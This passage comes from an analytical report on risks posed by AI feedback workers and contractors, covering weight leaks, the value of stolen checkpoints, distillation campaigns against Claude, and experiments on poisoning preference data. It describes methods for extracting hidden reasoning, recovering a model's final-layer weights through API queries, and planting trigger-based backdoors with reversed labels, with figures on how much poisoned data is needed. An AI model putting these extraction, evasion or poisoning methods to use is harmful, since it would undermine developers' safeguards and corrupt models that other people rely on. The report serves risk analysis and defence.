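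0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. One surviving copy is enough to make a thousand more. Takedowns can still make a model harder to find, which may be enough to put off people who are only curious. They will do much less to stop someone who wants it badly, and that person is usually the greater danger.

A developer can watermark a model by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. It can then compare a leaked file with its records and work out who received it. That may help it to sue the person or drop the customer, but the file still works just as well. A developer can also watermark a model's output, by subtly favouring some words over others, so that software can recognise the text later. Stanford did this in its public demonstration of Alpaca, where it also filtered harmful content, and admitted that people could get around both measures once they had the weights.

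The main benefit of tracing is that it may discourage people from leaking in the first place, but only if they know about it and have something to lose. The person who leaked LLaMA apparently included the download link by accident and may not have realised that it identified them. Many of the Sora artists signed their letter by name. Elwes wrote that they had decided to "burn their tokens", knowing that OpenAI would exclude them from the model and from its future programmes. A feedback worker earning $15 an hour on a project that could end tomorrow may have little more to lose than the artists did.

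Being able to revoke access helps only if the developer notices the misuse. OpenAI acted within three hours because the artists had announced what they were doing in an open letter. The people using Mythos Preview without permission kept quiet, and Anthropic took about two weeks to find out. If the artists had quietly sold access to a few film studios, OpenAI might have taken just as long to notice.

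The difference between the two kinds of access lasts for the life of the model. OpenAI eventually shut down Sora altogether, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* recorded, and people who had relied on it had to find an alternative. Meta could not shut down LLaMA in this way.

### Later leaks

Several more recent leaks sound similar but did not come from testers passing on weights. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, appeared on 4chan just before its official release. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* attributed the leak to files that had been "accidentally" exposed on Hugging Face. Meta was about to release the weights publicly, so the leak did little more than spoil the surprise.

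OpenAI had a similar slip in 2025, shortly before it released its gpt-oss models. Developers noticed pages for the models on Hugging Face and found a configuration file, which lists a model's dimensions but does not contain its weights. According to TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*, the pages belonged to accounts that featured OpenAI staff. OpenAI published the weights itself on 5 August, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*.

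The March 2026 leak at Anthropic exposed only information. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that an accidental data leak had revealed Mythos's existence while early-access customers were testing it. This was 12 days before the official announcement, which gave people who hunt for unreleased models some time to prepare.

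### What a stolen checkpoint is worth

Feedback workers join a model's training after pretraining, so any checkpoint they are rating already contains nearly all of what the developer spent on that stage. The LLaMA case gives a rough idea of how much this was in 2023. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or piece of text. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

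6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations.

An A100 chip that performs 150 trillion operations a second would need about a million hours to train the largest LLaMA model. At the rental price Presser mentioned, $2 an hour, that would cost $2 million, not counting staff, failed attempts and collecting the text. Alpaca's training took 24 chip-hours on a model about a ninth of the size, so the same training on the largest model might have taken around 220. At the same hourly price, and with the $500 for examples, that would have cost under $1,000. Someone who started from the leaked weights therefore avoided more than 99.9% of the computing cost of building a simple chatbot.

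That percentage would be much lower for a leading model in 2026, because developers now spend heavily on the later stages of training, including expert tasks and rubrics bought from vendors. A thief who wanted a model as good as the finished one would have to pay for equivalent work. How much they would save depends on when they took the checkpoint. A checkpoint taken late in the feedback process would include most of the later training and might be almost as good as the released model.

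A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining would be worth less, because a thief would need a huge collection of suitable text and the computers to process it to finish training. The thief might also lack the running averages that training software keeps for each weight and uses to decide how far to adjust it. These are usually in a separate file, and without them the thief would have to restart training carefully and lose some time.

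The thief might also get a model that had not yet learned to refuse anything, as LLaMA had not. This would save them little work, because anyone who has the weights can easily remove refusals from a finished model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed. It would be a mistake for a developer to guard its unfinished checkpoints more closely than its finished weights because only the finished ones refuse dangerous requests.

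A checkpoint also doesn't include the software used to run it. LLaMA's first users thought it was terrible, and people posted its bad answers on Twitter for days. Presser traced the problem mostly to the settings in Meta's text-generation program. The "temperature", which controls how often a model chooses less likely words, was too high, and nothing limited repetition. After he changed a few settings, LLaMA produced a detailed autobiography of an android from *Star Trek*.

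Presser fixed this in one sitting, though he already knew what to look for. A thief today would have more to rebuild, because much of a current model's usefulness for long tasks comes from software that lets it search, run programs and keep track of its work. Free versions exist, but a developer trains its model to work with the developer's own tools, and the model may do worse with others.

Hardware was the other obstacle in 2023. Even the smallest LLaMA model originally needed nearly 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than most people had at home. Analytics India Magazine reported that within days, hobbyists had compressed the models enough to run one on a single consumer graphics card. The largest current models may need racks of expensive chips even after compression, which would exclude most individuals but not a government or a large company.

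Such a thief would probably want the model for its own use. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argued that a country like Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allowed an exception for a model that had never been available to the public and offered the best performance for its price. An unreleased checkpoint could meet the first condition.

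The value of a stolen checkpoint also depends on what people can already download for free. LLaMA caused such excitement because few people outside large companies had been able to run anything as good themselves, although anyone could use ChatGPT through OpenAI's servers. By November 2026, George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, was describing freely available models as "almost as good" as the leading ones. His company sells protection against attackers who use these models, but if he is right, a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing last year's checkpoint. A checkpoint months ahead of the free models would be worth a great deal until they caught up, and those are the checkpoints that developers send to feedback workers before release.

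## Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can talk to a model but doesn't have its weights can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of doing this to Claude in 2026, using customer accounts or buying other people's conversations. The models involved were already on sale. No public case shows feedback workers supplying answers for distillation, so estimates of that risk have to rely on what customers did.

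### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The copier starts by choosing prompts, which largely determine what the student will learn. Someone who wants the student to program better needs prompts about difficult bugs, not general knowledge questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any customer might send such a prompt once, but copiers sent tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts.

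The copier then collects the teacher's answers and discards the bad ones. Software can check whether a program runs, and another model can grade answers that have no automatic test.

Training comes next. The student reads a prompt and the start of the teacher's answer, and predicts the next token. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, training tries to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

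where p is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote. A token the student thought 5% likely adds 3.0 to the total. Once the student thinks it 50% likely, it adds only 0.7.

To measure the gain, the copier tests the student on tasks that were not in the training data, both before and after training. A careful copier would also train a second student on the same number of answers from a weaker model. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether the first student gained from the teacher's ability or just from more practice.

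LawAI explains that in distillation, the student model traditionally learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, which contain more information than the answer alone. If the teacher assigned "doctor" a 60% probability and "physician" 35%, a student that sees only "doctor" can't learn that "physician" was also likely. People now also use the term for training on written answers and for having a strong model grade a weaker one during reinforcement learning.

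### Recovering weights from probabilities

Providers used to give customers some of these probabilities, which revealed part of the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of weights in two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in ordinary API queries.

The last layer turns an internal list of d numbers, h, into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. It uses a table W with one row for each token and d columns:

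z = Wh.

The model's width, d, is much smaller (1,024 in Ada) than its vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same 1,024 columns of W, whatever the prompt. An attacker who collects 2,000 lists can find d by calculating how many are independent of each other, which will be 1,024 for Ada. Factoring the lists then gives W, but with its columns mixed by an unknown table.

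OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token. Carlini's team raised the scores of a few tokens at a time until those tokens appeared among the most likely, then subtracted the amount they had added. They could work out the probabilities of all the tokens by repeating this.

The researchers did not recover the earlier layers, which do most of the computation, so they couldn't run a copy of either model. They also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering that model's last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI, for example, stopped customers from raising scores to reveal more probabilities.

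This method needs probabilities, which a feedback worker comparing two answers normally doesn't see, so it would not have worked from a rating page even in 2024. It might have worked with a stolen API key. Distillation needs only the text of the answers, which the worker can see.

### Why reasoning and tool use are worth more

A short reply gives a student little to imitate. Suppose the teacher finds that a program crashes because two functions close the same file. Its reply may be one corrected line, but its reasoning may include ruling out a network fault from an error log and then tracing the file through both functions. A student trained on that reasoning gets an example of how to look for bugs as well as the fix.

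Records of tool use are valuable for a similar reason. They show each command the model ran, what the computer returned, and what the model did when a test failed. Very little text like this existed on the web before models started producing it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls written reasoning a prime target for distillers. Anthropic found in its own research that the gains from distillation can spread well beyond the subjects in the copied text. A student model could become more capable in biology or cyberattacks even when that text contained little about either, and it would not inherit the classifiers that guard the teacher.

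Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and an encrypted reference that its servers can use to look up the original later in the conversation. Distillers have tried to get around this. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Another asked Claude to "translate" its previous reasoning into various languages. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the encrypted reference, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn it back into text.

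A feedback worker may not need these tricks. A developer has to show a model's reasoning to somebody to find out whether it is sound, and a worker who rates an agent's performance may need to see every command it ran. Workers also see the criteria for judging answers, along with several answers to the same prompt, sometimes from different versions of the model.

Summarising a model's reasoning, like blocking with classifiers, happens in the service around the model, so a developer has to set it up separately on each platform. A feedback platform can therefore lack a protection that customers have, as happened when Anthropic's biological filters were missing from feedback platforms. It is not publicly known whether workers on those platforms saw Claude's full reasoning.

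### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect using it as a reward model. It also showed Claude an answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there.

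Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. According to its February post, the companies used resellers that spread requests across large networks of accounts and replaced any accounts that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary requests from other customers.

The September threat report described much larger campaigns by seven companies, including the original three.

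| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Added a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with selected customers who were using coding tools |
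| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Extracted Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean it up |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its customers' earlier conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought conversations that resellers had recorded |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Set up its own reseller through a shell company |

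Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is up to about 860 per account, which is easy to distinguish from a person typing. Moonshot's traffic was better hidden. Over ten days, the company sent almost 300,000 customer requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day if it spread them evenly. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, because banning them one at a time achieves little.

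Some of the companies' customers suffered too. They thought they were using a Chinese model, but their requests, some containing passwords and internal documents, were going to an American company. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) led with Anthropic's allegation that Chinese models leaked Chinese users' data to Claude for distillation.

Neither disclosure mentions feedback platforms. All the September campaigns targeted models on general sale, and Anthropic said it had not observed attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. This makes it less likely that the contractors with the stolen key used Mythos Preview for distillation, which was Mowshowitz's main worry about them. They could still have done so without being detected, since Anthropic did not notice the stolen key until an outsider reported it.

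#### The replies

Much of the public rebuttal came from the Chinese government and commentators. On 8 September, US agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. The ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. It was responding to the advisory, since Anthropic did not publish its own report until 10 September.

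Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter that Reuters reported in June. Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, written for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

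The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic says it distils its own models to make cheaper ones, but that doesn't answer the allegations about fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the February accusations in a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Huxiu's commentary *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of China's AI model companies are politically stupid", 2026) made a more useful objection, that "distillation attack" combines three different things: breaking a contract, creating false accounts, and secretly forwarding users' requests. LawAI similarly thinks that policy should focus on illegitimate access. A feedback worker who sold conversations would be breaking a contract but wouldn't need a false account.

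#### How much the copying helped

The number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried to copy Claude but doesn't measure how well the copying worked. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures also do not measure how much China's AI sector depends on distillation. Anthropic said in February that these companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic competes with them and supports restricting chip sales to China, so it had reasons to emphasise this.

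In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher natolambert doubted that Chinese companies gain a lot by using the best American models as teachers during reinforcement learning. He argued that grading in this kind of training is too messy for a better grader to help much, and that a model like Fable costs too much to use that way. He noted Anthropic's statement that DeepSeek and others had used its models in a data pipeline resembling reinforcement learning, but said this did not mean the effect was substantial. There is better evidence that training on a model's written answers helps. In 2023, Stanford used 52,000 such answers to turn a base model into a passable chatbot, although teaching a model to follow instructions is much easier than making a good one better at reasoning.

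### Anthropic's definition and defences

According to the security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real gain on high-risk tests in coding, cyberattacks or biology. A large set of conversations about everyday topics, such as holiday plans, would therefore not count.

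The threshold is low compared with the campaigns. At its peak rate, Alibaba could have collected 10,000 exchanges in about five minutes. But Anthropic says it got significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than the distillers had collected. A small set of well-chosen examples can also improve a model a lot. Mercor reported a large gain from fewer than 2,000 tasks written by its specialists.

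Anthropic's main technical defence is to make transcripts less useful for training a student model. It has summarised Claude's reasoning by default since Opus 4. With Fable 5, it also began rewriting "connector text", the remarks a model makes between tool calls. These remarks often explain what the model has just learned and what it will try next, so they can reveal much of the reasoning that the summaries leave out. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces remarks of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases.

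Anthropic tested the defences by training base models on transcripts from its real service and measuring how much they improved. With the defences, these models improved clearly less on coding and cyberattack tests. The results were mixed in biology, even though much of Anthropic's other work on safeguards concerns biological weapons. The company described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people trying to get around them. By mid-July only Fable 5 had the full set of defences, and a fault had weakened the rewriting on one service for a few days after the model's launch.

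In Fable 5.1, Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, a common way to get Claude to reveal that reasoning. Anthropic also has classifiers that look for distillation, and it can require suspicious customers to prove their identity.

Hiding the model's reasoning hurts honest users, as Mowshowitz noted, because they see less of what the model is doing. It would do more harm in feedback work, because a worker who sees only a paraphrase can't easily judge whether the model's original explanation was honest or its plan sensible. The developer would have to choose between getting better feedback and making the transcripts less useful for copying the model.

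### How many feedback workers it would take

The average worker on Anthropic's unfiltered platforms had 2,660 exchanges, so

10,000 / 2,660 ≈ 3.8,

and about four average workers would have produced 10,000 exchanges between them.

Anthropic's threshold is in transcripts, however, and an exchange is only one message and its reply. A transcript records a whole conversation or task, which may contain one exchange or a hundred. If the average transcript contains k exchanges, the number of workers needed is

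10,000 × k / 2,660.

A copier would have needed 19 workers if each transcript had five exchanges, or 75 if each had 20. Even 75 would have been only 0.15% of the roughly 50,000 people with access, though the copier would have had to recruit them all and keep them quiet.

The 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign may represent only a few million tasks if Anthropic counts each request as an exchange, because an agent may send dozens of requests while working on one programming task. The feedback platforms' total of 133 million was nearly as large, but The Next Web reported that most of those conversations were short, so they probably contained much less reasoning and tool use per exchange.

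Rating tasks may also make poor training data because the worker doesn't choose the prompts. A distiller who wants coding ability can send only hard coding problems, while a worker may get a cover letter, a poem and a question about tax in the same hour. Red-teamers collect many refusals. Workers who write their own prompts under time pressure tend to write easy ones, and a student model learns little from answers it could already have given. If the platform mixes several checkpoints without labelling them, some of the answers will come from a weaker version of the teacher.

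A project with a few hundred specialist tasks, each with an ideal answer and a rubric, could be much more useful to a copier than thousands of ordinary chats. The rubrics would also give the worker a way to filter the model's answers.

The worker still has to get the text out. Copying it by hand would be slow, but a browser extension could save every page automatically unless the vendor's monitoring software detected it. The worker might then find a buyer, since SenseTime was already buying recorded conversations from other sources, though nobody is known to have sold feedback work this way.

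An API key removes most of these limits. A program sending one request every two seconds would make 10,000 requests in under six hours, and whoever ran it could choose the prompts. The contractors who obtained Anthropic's key had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. One person with a key like that is a greater distillation risk than several dozen people typing into a rating page.

### Whether early access is only a head start

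Most models go on sale soon after outside workers finish testing them, and then anyone who can get an account can collect a model's answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Hobbyists can collect answers too. TeichAI's *Qwen3.8 27B Fable Distill* is a freely downloadable model named after its teacher, Fable 5, and its page links to a public collection of Fable 5's transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool.

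For an ordinary model, then, a copier with access through feedback work gains a head start of a few weeks or months. Usually the copier would do better to wait for the release, because the unfinished model's answers might be worse and feedback work would yield far fewer of them than a large company could collect on the first day of sales.

Waiting doesn't help if the developer never releases the model. Anthropic had no plans to offer Mythos Preview to the public, and the August Risk Report disclosed a somewhat more capable system, "Model 2", that it intends to use only internally. There is no sign that feedback workers have used Model 2. If they did, their transcripts could contain examples of abilities that no customer could collect.

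The released version may also be harder to copy than the one workers used. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's skill at cyberattacks before releasing its own GLM 5.3, but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This seems to be the only distillation case in the September report that involved Anthropic's most capable classes of model. A feedback platform that offered Fable without the safeguards would have given Zhipu the answers it could not get as a customer, even months after the public release.

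## Experiments in which feedback corrupts the model

Feedback workers can change a model as well as copy its abilities through distillation, because the developer trains on their judgements. Even a worker who can only click "A is better" slightly changes the model's weights. In data poisoning, an attacker abuses this influence by planting training examples that make the model learn something its developer did not intend. Often the aim is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd word.

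Almost all the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately poisoned models. Most of the models were small and freely available, so the results are only a rough guide to what would happen to an unreleased commercial model.

### What a reversed label does

A reward model learns from each comparison by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the worker's choice. The usual loss is

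loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Here σ is the earlier formula that turns the gap between two scores into a predicted chance that the worker prefers one answer to the other. Suppose a safe answer scores 2 and a harmful one scores 0. If the worker prefers the safe answer, the gap is 2, the predicted chance is 88%, and the loss is 0.13. Training widens the gap slightly. If the worker reverses the label, the gap becomes −2, the predicted chance is 12%, and the loss is 2.13. Training now raises the harmful answer's score and lowers the safe one's.

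The strength of a label's push is one minus the predicted chance of that label. It is 0.12 for the honest label and 0.88 for the reversed one, a push more than seven times as strong.

Honest workers usually outnumber saboteurs by enough to make up for this. If 95 workers in 100 choose the safe answer and five reverse their labels, the effects of the opposing labels cancel out when the safe answer still scores well above the harmful one, by log(95/5), or about 2.9. Scattered sabotage therefore narrows the gap, but it can't reverse the order of the scores when honest workers mostly agree, unless the saboteurs are close to a majority.

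An attacker can avoid having honest labels contradict the reversed ones by using a trigger, a word that nobody else includes in prompts. If the attacker writes prompts containing the trigger and reverses the labels only on those, the reward model can learn to prefer harmful answers when the word is present and safe answers otherwise.

A worker can plant a new trigger only if they can write prompts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes attacks like this, which add new comparisons, from attacks that only flip the labels on existing pairs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls a rater who can only flip labels arguably the most realistic attacker. That description fits a worker who rates fixed answers, but most workers on Anthropic's platforms could converse freely, so they could write their own prompts.

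### The first test of the whole process

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether a malicious worker could plant a trigger that made a model comply with any harmful request. They used Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and about 42,500 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers and published in 2022. They added a secret word to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random sample of the comparisons. They then trained a reward model on the data and used it to train a language model by reinforcement learning.

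The smaller reward model gave these results. Accuracy here means how often it scored the safer answer higher.

| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy with the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% (about 425) | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 4% (about 1,700) | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% (about 2,130) | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (about 4,250) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

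With only 212 poisoned comparisons, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher more than half the time when the word was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a developer's usual tests would not have revealed the problem. The larger reward model was about equally vulnerable.

The language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr tested it on 224 prompts with and without the secret word, and the backdoor emerged only when they had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, ten times the share that had damaged the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the attacker can no longer label the answers. The language model has to produce a harmful answer to a prompt containing the secret word before the corrupted reward model can reward it, and such prompts were rare in the training data.

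The threshold varied with the backdoor's scope and the number of rounds of reinforcement learning. A backdoor limited to one topic worked at 3%, although it did not spread well to other harmful requests. A general backdoor also worked at 3% when the researchers ran two rounds instead of one, but it was weaker than the one at 5%.

Rando and Tramèr thought poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker, and described the training process as surprisingly robust. Their experiment made the attack easier in that nobody checked the labels and the poisoned prompts appeared again during reinforcement learning. But it also limited the attacker to old comparisons, whereas a worker talking to the current checkpoint could look for prompts that were especially effective against it.

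Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in supervised examples. Clean reinforcement learning then raised the rate of the planted behaviour on training prompts from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98%, because that behaviour earned higher rewards.

### Later tests on comparisons and ratings

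Many later experiments used direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. This method uses the same loss, but replaces each score with a measure of how much more likely the language model has become to write that answer since training began. The comparisons change the language model directly, which removes the stage where most of the poison failed in 2023.

Corrupting a small share of the feedback seems to be enough to poison a model. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on examining reward models, cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons planted a harmful backdoor through direct preference optimisation, and a study that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. The flipped labels in that study were chosen strategically, which probably takes more knowledge of the dataset than one worker has.

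Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest study, *PoisonBench*, with 22 models. In one test they poisoned 3% of the comparisons so that a common phrase would make a model mention a particular company or political subject. Averaged over four such targets, the increase in mentions varied across models from less than one percentage point to 82. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for one with 14 billion weights, while in the Yi family the larger model was more resistant.

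The attackers in that test had a language model rewrite the preferred answers to include the target. A worker who only chooses between two answers can't do this, but one who edits or writes answers can.

Fu and colleagues also found that triggers absent from the training data can activate a backdoor. They poisoned examples labelled with the years 2024 and 2025 and left those labelled 2022 and 2023 clean. The trained models gave less helpful answers when the prompt stated that the year was 2026 or 2027, but answered normally for 2020 and 2021. The models had apparently learned a rule about later dates, so a developer who removed the two original triggers would not have removed the behaviour.

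An attacker may not need a worker's account. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an ordinary user who could write prompts and give the answers a thumbs up or down, but could not write the answers. The user prompted the model so that it sometimes stated a falsehood, then rewarded it for doing so. In a test using false financial news, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 clean ones raised how often a model with 7 billion weights chose the false statement from 34% to 73%.

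Those were multiple-choice questions, which make the attack look stronger than it would be in normal use. When the researchers asked open questions, the models mostly answered as they had before the poisoning. Even when half of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the false information appeared in only 16% of open answers. The attack worked better at teaching the model to write insecure code. With 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000, the model's code contained a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Under direct preference optimisation, the attack on facts was much weaker, succeeding on about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open ones.

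*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar difference between the answers models prefer and the answers they write. After direct preference optimisation with 10% poisoned comparisons, two models preferred the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but showed the planted attitude in only some of their answers to new prompts. This may be because this kind of training widens the gap in probability between two answers without necessarily making the preferred one likely.

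The share of feedback an attacker must corrupt to poison a model depends on the training method, the attacker's goal, and whether researchers measure which answer the model ranks higher or what it writes.

### Whether the share or the number matters

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that diluting poisoned documents with clean text gave almost no protection in pretraining, which suggests that honest feedback from a large workforce might not protect a model from poisoned feedback. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean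 text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where they taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This result is closer to feedback work because contractors write fine-tuning examples, and the researchers suggested that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors. They did not test comparisons or reward models.

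The figure of 250 does not hold in every case either. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more complicated behaviour, in which an AI agent runs an attacker's command. They used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many, but the result was far less reliable. A model with 4 billion weights ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts containing the trigger. The backdoor did survive all the later training on clean data.

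#### When honest data makes the poison stronger

Clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from unrelated text. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and still answered everyone else in English.

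In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can link German to either. It mostly links German to the task, and that link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which makes the name a better explanation for the German than the task.

The researchers expressed this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

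L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching examples. With only 100 poisoned examples, it stays near 6% however much clean data there is. In the experiment, the model needed about 500.

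In a test closer to safety training, clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present. The effect was smaller than in the other test, and neither test used comparisons. But honest feedback, like the clean data in these experiments, consists of the same kind of task without the trigger. It could therefore help a reward model separate the trigger from everything else, though Clarke and colleagues did not test this.

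#### How many workers an attack would take

Suppose 50,000 people, about as many as had access to Anthropic's platforms, each contribute the same number of comparisons. If an attack requires 5% of the data, 2,500 of them must take part, however many comparisons each person contributes. If it instead requires a fixed number of comparisons, the number of people needed falls as each person contributes more.

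| What the attack requires | Workers needed at 100 comparisons each | Workers needed at 2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of all comparisons | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| About 2,130 comparisons | 22 | 1 |
| 250 comparisons | 3 | 1 |

The middle row is there because the 2023 experiment doesn't show whether the share of poisoned comparisons matters more than their number. Rando and Tramèr kept the size of the dataset the same, so 5% was always about 2,130 comparisons. They suspected that the share mattered more, because two rounds of reinforcement learning at 3% gave a weaker backdoor than one round at 5%, even though the two rounds included more triggered prompts in total. But the reward model in the 3% run was also less thoroughly corrupted, which could explain the difference. Hillel and colleagues varied the amount of clean data and found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered most. Their test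 used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, at most around ten thousand clean ratings, and no separate reward model.

The number of workers needed to corrupt a model could plausibly be anywhere from one to a few thousand. Narrowing that range would require repeating the 2023 experiment with the same 2,130 poisoned comparisons and ten or a hundred times as many clean ones.

It would be surprising if 250 comparisons had as much effect as 250 poisoned documents, because a comparison gives the attacker much less control. The attacker chose every token in the poisoned documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each, and pretraining teaches a model to predict all of them. A worker comparing answers makes one choice between two texts that the model wrote. If there is a separate reward model, that choice affects the language model only through the reward model's scores, and only if the language model later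 writes something similar. A worker who writes ideal answers has control much closer to that of a document's author.

Real workforces also divide the work less evenly than this example does. The most prolific workers on Anthropic's early project each supplied about 4% of the data on average, so two of them together could have supplied more than 5%. On a specialist project with 300 experts, 5% of the workforce is 15 people. An attacker might not need to recruit anyone if they could change the instructions that honest workers follow, as strangers could have done with some of Scale AI's open documents.

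### Careless work and sabotage at AI companies

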